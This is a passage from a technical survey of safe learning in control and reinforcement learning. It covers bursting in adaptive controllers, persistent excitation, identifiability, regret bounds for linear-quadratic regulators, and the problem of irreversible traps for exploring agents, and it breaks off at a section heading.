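An adaptive controller that successfully holds a system steady can be as short of information as one affected by the turn-off effect. Its estimates may drift for a long time while the system stays steady. When something then disturbs the system, the controller acts on the bad estimates and the error suddenly becomes large. The disturbance also supplies new information, so the estimates improve and the system settles until the next disturbance. Engineers call this bursting. Espana and Praly (1993) credit Anderson with suggesting, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), that bursts result from a lack of persistent excitation.

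Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the problem to one unknown parameter. The real system is

yₜ₊₁ = θ₀yₜ + a + uₜ,

but the controller's model leaves out the constant a. At each step the controller chooses the input that would bring the output to a target y₀ if its estimate of θ₀ were right. Once the output is steady, the data reveal only the total θ₀y₀ + a, and the estimator attributes all of it to θ₀. With θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the estimate settles at 2.4. The output is exactly on target, so an operator watching it would see nothing wrong.

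The wrong estimate leaves the system close to instability. With an estimate of 2.4, any small deviation changes sign at each step and shrinks to 90% of its previous size, so it dies away slowly. For Åström's settings, the resting point becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.95. He also simulated the unstable case for 2,000 steps, and the output repeatedly broke away from its target and returned. It returns because the neglected constant matters less when the output is large, so the new data bring the estimate back towards the true value.

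Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that smaller disturbances do not necessarily produce smaller bursts. Suppose the true gain is 1, the learner's estimate can be anywhere from 0 to 5, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.01. While the inputs stay below 0.0025, a disturbance of four times the input is within that limit and makes the system look exactly as if its gain were 5, so the estimate converges to 5. When an input of 1 then arrives, the learner predicts an output of 5, but the actual output is about 1. If the disturbance is ten times smaller, inputs ten times smaller produce the same false estimate and the same error of about 4. The worst burst depends on the size of the later input and the range of gains allowed for the estimate.

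This is a worst case, since real disturbances seldom mimic the effect of a wrong parameter. It also exposes a weakness in the definition of persistent excitation, because Tsakalis's tiny inputs satisfy it with a tiny α. Enough excitation relative to the disturbance protects the learner, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists this among the main lessons of the field. The paper's discussion of bursting applies to any system that someone tries to identify and control at the same time.

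One partial remedy is a dead zone, in which the estimator ignores errors no larger than the expected disturbance. Tsakalis shows that this cannot limit the peak error if the parameters change, because with no input a parameter can move across its whole range undetected. Another partial remedy, demonstrated in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023), is to pull the parameter estimate towards a fixed initial guess. In the paper's example, a standard estimator received mostly uninformative data and its parameter estimate drifted, which produced a growing error in the estimated state whenever the input rose to 1. Pulling the estimate towards the guess prevents this, but how much it helps depends on how accurate the guess is.

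### Adding noise without breaking the limits

The direct remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show how to do this without violating limits on the state or the input. Their system is linear, with unknown matrices A and B:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ.

The learner starts with rough estimates of A and B, bounds on their errors, and a bound on the natural disturbance w. It then decides how much random noise η it would like to add to the inputs. Since η reaches the state through B, the learner can treat Bη + w as a single, larger disturbance. It searches for a controller that keeps every state and input within limits for every system the bounds allow and every disturbance up to the larger size. The search is a convex optimisation, which computers solve reliably, and any solution certifies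 that the controller is safe. If there is no solution, the learner has to add less noise.

With a certified controller K, the learner applies

u = Kx + η

and records what happens. Without η, the input would depend entirely on the states and the data could not separate the two effects. Finally, the learner fits A and B to the record by least squares and designs a new controller with the tighter error bounds.

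Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the estimation error is at most of order

(σ_w/σ_η) × √((n + d)/T),

where σ_w and σ_η are the sizes of the natural and added noise, n and d are the numbers of states and inputs, and T is the length of the run. This is the single-gain calculation again for a whole system: halving the added noise quadruples the time needed.

The method was tested on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, both limited to ±8, and a push limited to ±4. The natural disturbance was at most 0.1 and the added noise at most 0.5, so the controller had to withstand about six times the natural disturbance. The estimates improved steadily over 400 trials. Tightening the limits on the state reduced the largest noise that could be certified. Reducing the initial uncertainty allowed the controller to tolerate both tighter limits and more noise.

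The guarantee on the final controller's performance did not apply with model errors of 0.05 or more, but with errors of 0.03 or less, the guaranteed performance was close to the best possible. By the square-root rule, reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.03 takes a little under three times as much data.

All of this depends on the initial estimates and their bounds, without which Dean and colleagues say no safety guarantee would be possible. If the bounds are wrong, the certificate covers the wrong set of systems. If they are right but too loose, the search may find no safe controller for any amount of added noise, and the experiment cannot start.

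Excitation also lets the learner be less cautious later. The safety filter of Farokhi and colleagues changes each proposed input as little as possible to keep the next state within its limits. It keeps the state away from those limits by a margin that covers both model error and noise. Persistent excitation shrinks the part for model error to zero. The part for noise can be very large unless the filter also learns how the noise behaves. For two state variables and a 1% chance of violation at each step, it is 20 times the largest standard deviation the noise could have.

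### Choosing what to excite

Random noise disturbs a system in every direction, including directions the learner already understands. If the learner excites only the directions it still needs to learn about, it can get the same information with less disturbance.

One way to excite the system is to build the input from chosen frequencies. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) uses the spectral lines of such an input to bound the parameter error after an experiment of finite length. *Beyond Asymptotics* (2025) extends the approach to cover disturbances and the transient response at the start of the experiment. Convex optimisation then selects inputs guaranteed to reach a required accuracy. The best frequencies depend on the system, which the learner does not yet know, so the design must also allow for that uncertainty.

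The gain from choosing the best input instead of random noise varies enormously. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) study a learner that must pick the true linear system from a finite list of candidates, with a limit on the average power of its inputs. They derive a lower bound on the data any reliable method needs, and compare the best possible input with random noise spread evenly over all inputs.

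In their first example, the system has a single input, and the two candidates differ in one entry of A, which is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. Random noise is optimal here by this measure. They then add d further inputs, which drive parts of the system that the learner already knows. The best design puts no power into these inputs and needs no more data than before. Random noise wastes most of its power on them, and it needs roughly d + 1 times as many samples when the inputs are much stronger than the natural noise.

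The second example is more encouraging for safety than the paper's title. A learner that knows which part of the system is uncertain can avoid disturbing the rest. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore weaken the definition of persistent excitation for a finite list of candidate systems. The inputs only have to make the true system behave differently from each of the other candidates, rather than excite every direction.

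### Learning while doing the job

In Dean and colleagues' method, the learner experiments first and then designs its final controller. In *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026), the learner does both at once. The system is stable and linear, and its output depends on a limited number of recent inputs. The learner starts with a Gaussian belief about each coefficient. It must make the output follow a moving target while keeping the output, excluding measurement noise, within a fixed limit.

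At every step the learner plans several inputs ahead, applies the first and plans again. The plan must respect the limit for every set of coefficients in a region that contains the true ones with high probability. The learner replaces this region only with a smaller one that lies inside it and still contains the true coefficients with the required probability. It also divides its total allowance for error, δ, among all its updates. The probability of any violation over the whole run is then at most δ, provided that the initial belief is right and a safe plan exists at the first step.

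The objective includes a bonus for excitation, as in some of the approximations to dual control, but Liu and Khosravi point out that this may not be enough. The bonus depends on the total size of the inputs, so a large constant input would increase the bonus while revealing only the static gain. They therefore add a small random perturbation and leave room for it within the limits. The uncertainty about every coefficient then eventually goes to zero, however small the perturbation. The proof doesn't bound how long this takes, and the earlier calculation shows that it can take a very long time when the amplitude is tiny.

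In one simulation, the output had to stay within ±200 while the target swung between −240 and 240. At first the output hardly followed the target. Once the learner had more observations than unknown coefficients, the region of uncertainty shrank markedly and tracking improved. In the run shown, the output stayed below 200 while the target was above it. A version that planned for average cost learned faster than one that planned for the worst case, which used more cautious inputs.

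The method requires neither informative data nor a ready-made safe controller at the start, but the setting provides a safe fallback that is nearly as useful. Because the system is stable and its output depends only on recent inputs, applying no input brings the output to zero, which is safe. A learner controlling an aircraft or an unstable reactor could not rely on zero input for safety.

### When small signals are not enough

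Everything so far assumes that the system is linear, so its response to a large input is a scaled-up version of its response to a small one. In a nonlinear system, the two responses may have little in common.

Suppose a system's response to an input u is bu + cu³ plus noise of variance 1, and the learner already knows b. With inputs of amplitude A, the standard error for c after N samples is 1/(A³√N). The error is large for small inputs because cubing makes them far smaller. The table gives the data needed for a standard error of 0.01 at one sample per second.

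| Amplitude | To learn b in a linear system | To learn c when b is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 samples (under 3 hours) | 10,000 samples (under 3 hours) |
| 0.5 | 40,000 samples (11 hours) | 640,000 samples (a week) |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 samples (12 days) | 10 billion samples (over 300 years) |

The cubic term in this example is present at every amplitude, so enough samples would reveal it even if the inputs were small. Suppose instead that the valve's motor has a fuse that blows at a setting of 0.8. Below that setting the motor behaves as if there were no fuse, so a learner that uses only smaller inputs needs prior knowledge of the system to learn about the fuse, however many samples it takes.

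Persistent excitation is harder to arrange in nonlinear systems. *Adaptation and Parameter Estimation in Systems with Unstable Target Dynamics* defines a nonlinear version, which requires that any two candidate parameter values produce noticeably different predictions at some moment in every time window. Whether this happens depends on the states the system visits, which the designer may be unable to predict. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020), a paper on robots that move a load together, notes that simple rules for choosing the target signal exist for linear systems but not for nonlinear ones. In practice, engineers use signals with many frequencies and hope they are enough.

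Safe learning of a nonlinear system is still possible with the right assumptions. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no prior model or backup controller. The learner is given a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region and guarantees that some available input can always keep it inside. It is also given limits on how fast the system can move and how irregular its dynamics can be. When the learner cannot yet tell which inputs are safe, it tries informative ones and measures quickly enough to find a safe one before the system reaches the edge.

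The learner must therefore collect enough data before the system reaches the edge. If the edge is 1 metre away and the system can move at no more than 10 metres per second, the learner has at least a tenth of a second. If it needs 500 measurements, it must take 5,000 per second to be sure of finishing in time. It needs more measurements when the bound on irregularity allows a more irregular system. With the kind of smoothness that Capone and colleagues assume, no finite bound allows for a fuse, because a fuse's response jumps at a single setting.

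## Identifiability: what safe data cannot tell apart, and what that costs

If all the inputs keep the valve setting below 0.8, varying them more within that range cannot reveal a fuse that blows at 0.8, so the fuse is a problem of identifiability rather than excitation.

Identifiability concerns whether the available data could ever distinguish one candidate description of a system from another. Persistent excitation concerns whether the inputs a learner actually used were rich enough to do so. The two-parameter valve held at a constant setting was identifiable but badly excited. Other systems have the opposite trouble. If the heat from a heater depends on the product of its power c and its efficiency d,

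y = c·d·u + noise,

then c = 2, d = 3 and c = 1, d = 6 produce the same data for every input anyone could apply. A meter that measures c would make d identifiable, and so would a data sheet that gives c. What a learner can identify therefore depends on its measurements, the inputs it may use and the candidates it has already ruled out.

### One feedback rule, many systems

Feedback can make systems indistinguishable even when nothing is forbidden. Take a system with one state and one input,

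x′ = ax + bu + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and each step costs x² + u². An operator who knows neither a nor b has found that the rule u = −x keeps the system steady. Under that rule

x′ = (a − b)x + noise,

so a long record fixes a − b very precisely and gives no other information about a and b.

For a known system, the best rule is u = −kx, with gain k = abp/(1 + b²p). Here p is the positive solution of p = 1 + a²p/(1 + b²p), and it equals the lowest possible average cost per step. The table compares three systems that look identical under u = −x.

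| a, b | a − b | Average cost under u = −x | Best gain k | Average cost with best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.38 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| 1.45, 1.05 | 0.4 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 2.38 |

Changing the gain based on a wrong guess about the system can be worse than leaving it alone. If the real system is (0.9, 0.5) and the operator switches to a gain of 0.32, which is best for (0.7, 0.3), the average cost rises from 2.38 to 2.45.

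A certainty-equivalent learner can get stuck here permanently. Suppose the real system is (0.9, 0.5), but early noise has led the learner to estimate (1.45, 1.05). The best gain for that estimate is 1, so the learner applies u = −x. It correctly predicts that each state will be 0.4 times the previous one plus noise, so no later measurement contradicts the estimate. The learner therefore keeps the same gain, and its regret grows in proportion to T, by about 0.26 per step.

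*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) calls such estimates unfalsifiable and shows that they are rare. In the example, they form a curve in the plane of possible values of a and b, and a random perturbation will almost certainly move the estimate off that curve. The paper's learner therefore occasionally perturbs its estimate at random, by an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/4) after n steps. The paper proves that the learner's regret then grows no faster than √n log n.

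### Information in each direction

Fisher information measures how sharply data pin down a parameter. For a single measurement y whose probability density p depends on a parameter θ, it is

I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(y; θ)/∂θ)²].

If y follows a bell curve with mean μ(θ) and variance σ², the Fisher information from one step is (dμ/dθ)²/σ², the squared sensitivity of the mean divided by the noise variance. Information from successive steps adds up to a total I, and no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/I.

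When there are several unknown parameters, the data may carry plenty of information about some combinations of them and none about others. In the one-state system, raising a by v₁ and b by v₂ shifts the expected next state by v₁x + v₂u. The information in that direction after T steps is the expected value of

Σ (v₁xₜ + v₂uₜ)².

Under u = −x, each term becomes (v₁ − v₂)²xₜ². If the operator already knows b, each step adds about 1.19 units of information about a, and after 10,000 steps the standard error of a is about 0.009. If a and b rise by the same amount, the information is zero at every step, so a longer record doesn't help. Such a combination is called a null direction.

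Noise constantly moves the state in this example, but (x, u) always lies on the line u = −x, so the data are not persistently exciting no matter how much the state moves.

Zero Fisher information is a local property and does not always rule out identification. A measurement of θ³ plus noise has zero Fisher information about θ at θ = 0, because the slope of θ³ is zero there, but enough measurements will still distinguish θ = 0 from θ = 1. In the feedback example, however, no amount of data can identify a and b, because adding any constant to both leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

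### Pairs that no permitted experiment separates

The fuse and the feedback rule are both examples of a general argument about two candidate systems. The argument has five premises, and most proposals for safe learning rely on one of them being false.

| Premise | Remedy that denies it |
|---|---|
| The learner cannot rule out either system in advance | Prior knowledge, such as a known parameter or a limit on how abruptly the response can change |
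| Both systems respond in the same way to every permitted input | A sensor that measures something else |
| The learner uses only permitted inputs until it can tell the systems apart | Accepting some risk, or trying the forbidden input where it can do no harm |
| The learner has no other source of information | Advice, or records from someone who has already tried |
| The two systems call for different decisions | A decision that is good enough for both |

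If all five hold, the learner's first input cannot depend on which system is real. The first measurement then has the same distribution for both systems, so the second input does too, and the same is true at every later step. The learner therefore cannot tell the systems apart, however long it runs, however cleverly it chooses inputs, and even if it randomises them. Two AI models are such a pair if they respond the same way to every test a developer is willing to run.

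The argument also quantifies what a learner gives up by being cautious. Suppose that a setting of 0.9 would be harmless and useful on a motor without a fuse. Until the learner first goes to 0.8 or above, its behaviour has the same distribution for both motors, so it is equally likely to go that high on either motor. If it must keep the chance of blowing a fuse to 1%, it has at most a 1% chance of ever using the upper range on a motor without a fuse.

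The problem is much less severe in the feedback example, because the operator can depart from u = −x at any time. Any departure, however small, separates the candidates given enough steps. The operator holds back only because departing from a good rule worsens performance, and the question is by how much.

### The price of an informative departure

Suppose the learner applies u = −kx + η, where η is a small random probe. The next state is then

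x′ = (a − bk)x + bη + noise.

The system's own noise moves x enough to estimate a − bk without probes, but estimating b separately requires them. If E is the sum of η² over all the probes, the standard error of b is 1/√E.

Near the best rule, the cost of a departure grows with its square, so the probes cost roughly E in total. The remaining error leaves the gain wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√E. That raises the cost of each later step in proportion to 1/E, or T/E over a run of T steps. Apart from constants, the learner pays

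E + T/E.

For T = 10,000, the total is 1,010 both at E = 10, where the learner keeps using a poor gain, and at E = 1,000, where the probes themselves add too much. The minimum is 200, at E = √T = 100. For the system (0.9, 0.5), both constants are about 1.5, so the best E is still close to 100 and the total is about 310. The best controller would incur a running cost of about 21,000 over the same run, so not knowing the system adds roughly 1.5%.

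A learner that knew b would not need to probe, because the natural noise would supply enough information for its squared error to fall like 1/t. Adding up 1/t over T steps gives about log T, which is 9.2 for 10,000 steps and 13.8 for a million. The corresponding figure at a million steps for a learner that doesn't know b is 2,000.

### Why no method does better

The sum E + T/E describes one way of learning, but *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* proves that no method can achieve regret of lower order than √T, as Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured. Small errors in the estimates add regret only in proportion to their square, which in simpler learning problems is enough for regret of order log T. The proof shows why it is not enough here.

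A lower bound of this kind has to cover more than one system, since a controller built on a lucky guess has no regret at all. The proof starts from a system with matrices A and B and best rule u = −Kx, and compares it with alternatives of the form

A + ΔK, B + Δ,

where Δ is any small matrix. Under the best rule the changes cancel, so all the alternatives produce the same data. Their best rules generally differ from K by an amount proportional to Δ. A learner that does well on every alternative must therefore be able to detect Δ, which forces it to depart from K even when K is right. The hardest alternatives lie at a distance of order T^(−1/4), about 0.1 for T = 10,000, which is also the standard error that 100 units of probing buy in the one-state example.

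With dₓ state variables and dᵤ inputs, the worst-case regret of the best possible method is of order √(dᵤ²dₓT), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables adds about 40%. A simple method achieves this rate by acting on its current estimates, adding random noise whose variance falls like 1/√t, and re-estimating the system each time the amount of data doubles. It needs an initial controller already known to keep the system stable. More sophisticated exploration can improve the constant but not the rate.

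Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, reach the same order in a way that makes the reason easier to see. They summarise their idea informally as

Fisher information(π) = Fisher information(π\*) + O(regret),

where π is any policy and π\* is the optimal one. A policy that stays close to the optimal one gathers little information that the optimal one would not. In a null direction of the optimal policy the first term on the right is zero, so a policy with regret R gathers information of order R at most. If the best gain depends on that direction, the squared error in the gain is at least of order 1/R, which costs at least of order T/R over the run. This cost is part of the regret, so R is at least of order T/R, and therefore at least of order √T.

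The constant in front of √T can matter more than the rate. For an unstable one-state system, Ziemann and Sandberg's lower bound grows without limit as the input becomes weaker, whereas the bound in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* shrinks to zero and becomes uninformative. They also report that their later work with Anastasios Tsiamis uses their bounds to show that such properties can increase regret exponentially. Regret can thus be 1.5% of the running cost in one example and prohibitively large in another.

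In some control problems, learning about the system does not require controlling it less well. Ziemann and Sandberg point to a 1986 result by Michel Gevers and Lennart Ljung, who showed that when a controller only minimises the variance of the output, with no penalty on inputs, the best experiment for designing it is to run that controller.

### What the learner can leave unknown

The lower bounds apply only when the missing information would change the best rule. Knowing something about the system's structure can sometimes ensure that it would not. Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues show that regret falls to order log²T if the learner's prior knowledge ensures that an error in the estimated closed-loop behaviour never leads to a disproportionately large error in the gain. The learner might know, for example, which entries of A and B are zero. With three state variables and three inputs, the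 two matrices have 18 entries in total. If A is invertible, prior knowledge has to reduce the number of free values to nine or fewer.

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, a paper from September 2026, finds the exact boundary for a broad class of systems. The entries of A and B are linear functions of an unknown parameter θ, plus known constants, and the learner knows a nominal value θ₀ close to the truth. Let K be the best gain at θ₀. For a small change v in θ, write A[v] and B[v] for the resulting changes in the matrices, and define two quantities:

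Zv = A[v] − B[v]K, the change in closed-loop behaviour while the learner keeps using K;

DK[v], the rate at which the best gain changes in the direction v.

A change with Zv = 0 is invisible under the current rule, and Liu shows that these are exactly the directions with zero Fisher information. Controller identifiability is the condition

ker Z ⊆ ker DK,

where ker means the set of changes that the map sends to zero. In words, every change that the learner cannot see under the best rule leaves the best rule as it was.

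Liu proves that the worst-case regret of the best possible policy then takes one of three forms. The one-state system provides an example of each.

| Condition at θ₀ | Growth of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DK = 0 | Bounded | a = 0 is known and only b is unknown, so the best input is zero for every b |
| Controller identifiability holds and DK ≠ 0 | log T | b = 0.5 is known and a is unknown |
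| Controller identifiability fails | √T | a and b are both unknown, near 0.9 and 0.5 |

In the last case, the invisible change raises b by some amount and a by 0.62 times as much. The best gain then rises by about 0.82 times the change in b, so the learner has to sacrifice some performance to detect the change.

Another of Liu's examples has two separate channels:

z′ = az + u₁ + noise, y′ = bu₂ + noise.

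The next value of y does not depend on its present value, so applying u₂ never helps and the best u₂ is zero whatever b is. Under the best rule, the learner therefore never sees the effect of b. It can estimate a alone and achieve regret of order log T without ever learning b. Liu's algorithm exploits this by estimating only the visible part of θ. In simulations of a related system lasting 16,384 steps, the error in the full parameter stayed close to the size of the part the algorithm ignored, while the error in the controller kept falling.

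These results assume the learner already knows a lot about the system. In the main theorem, the true parameter lies within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of θ₀. In a region this small, a learner that ignores its data and keeps using K already has regret of order √T, so learning does not improve the rate when controller identifiability fails. In a wider region, an invisible change that is harmless at θ₀ can matter once the visible part of the parameter has moved, and Liu's upper bound then includes a term proportional to T.

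A learner needs to identify only what would change its decision, but in linear-quadratic control this excludes less than one might expect. Liu proves that if A is invertible, controller identifiability requires the learner to be able to identify the whole system under the best rule, except for parameters that don't affect A or B. Almost every matrix is invertible, so a learner can be ignorant of some of the system's behaviour without harm only if the system has special structure, such as a state that has no effect on the next one.

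Coarser decisions require less precise knowledge of the system. The best gain is a continuous quantity, so it shifts a little with almost any change in the system. Whether a driver can safely approach a wall at 100 km/h from 50 metres is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes if the brakes can slow the car by more than about 7.7 metres per second squared. The driver doesn't need to know exactly how far above that threshold the brakes are.

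### A low total cost does not rule out disaster

These bounds limit only the total running cost. A regret of 200 over 10,000 steps could come from 0.02 at every step or from a single step at which the state is 14 units from its target, far enough to burst the tank.

Distant systems are also more worrying than nearby ones. Under u = −x, the system (5.4, 5.0) produces exactly the same data as (0.9, 0.5). Suppose an operator who believes the system is the milder one reduces the gain from 1 to 0.62 to save effort. On the milder system, the average cost falls from 2.38 to 2.12. On the other system, each state is about 2.3 times the last, so a deviation of 1 grows to more than 3,000 in ten steps.

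The theorems exclude this case by assumption. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* lets the learner use a new gain only after an initial period has made its estimates accurate enough, and Liu restricts the true system to a region where the nominal controller keeps everything stable. The matching upper and lower bounds of order √T therefore don't establish whether learning is safe.

In this example, unlike with the fuse, the operator can learn safely by doing things in the right order. If it keeps the gain at 1 and adds probes of ±0.1, each probe shifts the next state by 0.05 in the milder system and by 0.5 in the other. Fewer than 200 probes distinguish the two with 99.9% confidence, and the system remains stable throughout. The operator should consider reducing the gain only after it has told them apart.

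### When a limit forces the learner to explore

Schiffer and Janson (2024) report in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that a hard limit on the state can make learning easier by supplying "free exploration", even though it rules out some informative inputs. They study the one-state system with a and b unknown. Gaussian noise can carry the state past any fixed limit, so they apply the limit to the expected next state, ax + bu, which must stay between two given values at every step. The probability that the learner breaks this rule must approach zero as the run gets longer.

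The pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) illustrate the effect. Suppose the expected next state must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and noise has pushed the state to 2. The usual input of −2 would give an expected next state of 0.8 under either candidate, which is outside the limit. The mildest input that is safe for both candidates is −3. It gives an expected next state of 0.3 for one candidate and 0.5 for the other, so the data can now distinguish them. About 540 such steps, all taken for safety, would identify the correct candidate with 99% confidence.

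The limit matters because it breaks the fixed proportion between state and input. A controller that follows u = −kx most of the time but departs from it near the limit produces pairs (x, u) that no longer lie on one line. Schiffer and Janson prove that if this happens often enough, the estimation error falls like 1/√t without any added noise. Saligrama's driver benefits similarly, because braking fully both stops the car and shows how strong the brakes are. A limit that a learner could satisfy by doing nothing would not have this benefit.

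The exploration counts as free only because Schiffer and Janson measure regret against controllers that know the system and obey the same limit. Those controllers also have to push hard near the limit, so the extra effort cancels out in the comparison. The input of −3 still takes 9 units of effort, where −2 would have taken 4.

A hard limit also increases the regret caused by uncertainty. An uncertain learner has to keep a margin from the limit proportional to its error, and this adds regret at every step in proportion to the error rather than its square. The total to minimise becomes E + T/√E instead of E + T/E. For T = 10,000 the minimum rises from 200 to about 880, and in general it grows like T^(2/3), the rate that Dean and colleagues had reached for systems with limits. If the limit itself makes the error shrink like 1/√t, the margins over 10,000 steps add up to about 200. The extra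 information then offsets the regret from the extra caution, and total regret returns to order √T.

This requires noise large enough, relative to the distance between the limits, to push the learner against a limit in a constant share of steps. In a sequel with the same title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) remove that condition for controllers that follow a linear rule except where the rule would break a limit. Their algorithm explores for about √T steps and then determines whether the limits are tight or loose. If they are tight, it relies on the exploration they supply. If they are loose, it uses the best controller for a system without limits and corrects it when necessary. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a run of 10,000 steps then needs corrections in at most a tenth of the steps, and each adds about 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 100. Regret is of order √T in both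 cases, up to logarithmic factors.

Both papers treat only one state and one input, and both require substantial knowledge before the first step. The learner must have intervals that contain a and b, and an initial controller that keeps the expected state inside the limits with a little room for probing. Both papers note that without any prior knowledge, no first action is safe for every possible system. Even fairly narrow intervals may not be enough. Suppose the learner knows only that a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, and the state is again 2. The input must be −4.3 or lower to respect the upper limit if the system is (0.9, 0.3), but −3.8 or higher to respect the lower limit if it is (0.7, 0.5), so no input is safe for both. Schiffer and Janson know of no work that establishes exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

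## Irreversible harm: the risk of trying everything

The regret bounds so far apply to learners that can correct their mistakes. A deviation of 2 incurs a penalty, and then the controller brings the system back. The controller can't undo a burst tank or a blown fuse this way. The simplest example of this difference involves two doors.

### Two doors

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem with bounded rewards, a learner faces two identical doors and cannot go back after walking through either. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the other to no reward ever again. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, note that if each door is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 over T steps, even if it knows everything else about the environment.

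Suppose the learner may also wait in the corridor for as long as it likes, and its designer wants it to find the good door with probability at least 40%, whichever door that is. Waiting reveals nothing, so the learner's chance of choosing a given door can't depend on whether that door is good. To meet the requirement, it must choose each door with probability at least 40%, so it dies with probability at least 40% whichever door is fatal.

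*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments to show that every policy has regret proportional to T in at least one of them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a learner that must allow for traps therefore can't be sure of sublinear regret, even with only a finite list of candidate environments.

### Why most guarantees assume there are no traps

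The room behind the fatal door is a trap, because the learner can't get from there to anything better. In the terminology of Cohen and colleagues, an environment is ergodic if the learner can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by choosing suitable actions. It can then undo every mistake. (Usage varies. Osband and Van Roy call such environments "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for those in which the learner can reach every state whatever policy it follows.)

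In an ergodic environment, a learner that makes a mistake loses no more than the reward it misses on the way back. If the bad door led to a passage that returned to the corridor in 50 steps, the learner could try either door, walk back if it was wrong and take the other. Its regret would be about 50, whether the run lasted a thousand steps or a million. The diameter, d, is the longest journey of this kind that a learner may need to make. For an environment with S states and A actions, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound on regret over T steps of order √(SAdT), which increases as the way back gets longer. A trap has no way back, so the diameter is infinite and a guarantee that depends on it no longer limits the regret.

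Most learning theory therefore assumes ergodicity or periodic resets. Resets are a reasonable assumption for a simulated robot, which can fall down the stairs repeatedly, but a poor one for a surgical robot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, report that fewer papers rely instead on prior knowledge of the dangers, and fewer still let the learner ask for help.

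*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a looser condition called recoverability. An agent that has behaved as badly as possible until now must still be able to obtain most of the available value by behaving optimally from now on, and the recovery must come soon enough to matter to the agent. This timing requirement is severe for an agent that always looks the same distance ahead, because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

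### Optimal from wherever the agent stands

Another way to keep a guarantee when there may be traps is to stop counting opportunities the agent has already lost. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) introduced two standards of this kind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h, written V^π_ν(h), is a weighted average of the agent's expected future rewards, with later rewards weighted less. V\*_ν(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve after the same history.

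An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V\*_ν(hₜ) − V^π_ν(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1,

where hₜ is the history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to zero. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any accuracy. The class is enormous, and includes worlds whose laws change at step one million.

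Suppose an agent can play two slot machines, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and one that pays out one-third of the time. If it plays the worse machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it satisfies the weak standard in this case because those plays become rare, but it fails the strong standard because they never stop.

An agent can meet both standards even after a fatal mistake. Once it has gone through the fatal door, it receives 0 whatever it does. No agent could do better from there, so it counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that an agent could even meet the weak standard by walking into traps, since the best policy inside a trap may be easy to find.

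Such agents exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. The 2011 paper proved that the strong standard is unattainable under all reasonable ways of discounting, but the proof covers only agents that do not randomise, and Inq does. Simple exploration rules fail. Suppose the agent can learn something only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it explores at step t with probability 1/t. The chances add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so on average the agent only ever explores at one of these steps. It needs to explore far more than this to do well in every computable environment.

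### Killed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that exploring this much is fatal or nearly so, provided that the agent's value in its actual environment does not approach 1. Under this assumption, which they call No Heaven, the agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the time that matters to its value.

The theorem also needs a definition of what it means for an event to stay within the agent's reach. An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are

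- a recognisable situation that keeps recurring for ever,
- a fixed plan that a computer program could carry out,
- a number of steps, k, and
- a probability ε greater than zero,

such that following the plan for k steps from that situation causes E with probability at least ε every time. For example, a delivery robot might pass the top of a staircase every morning, where turning left and driving for three steps would have a 1% chance of wrecking it. If no such combination exists, E has become inaccessible.

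The theorem is that if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.

The paper's title takes E to be the agent's destruction, and "incapacitated" means that the agent can no longer cause E. E could also be a fire in the building or a win at chess. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the situation to recur in a positive share of all steps, not just infinitely often.

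### The proof: one more try

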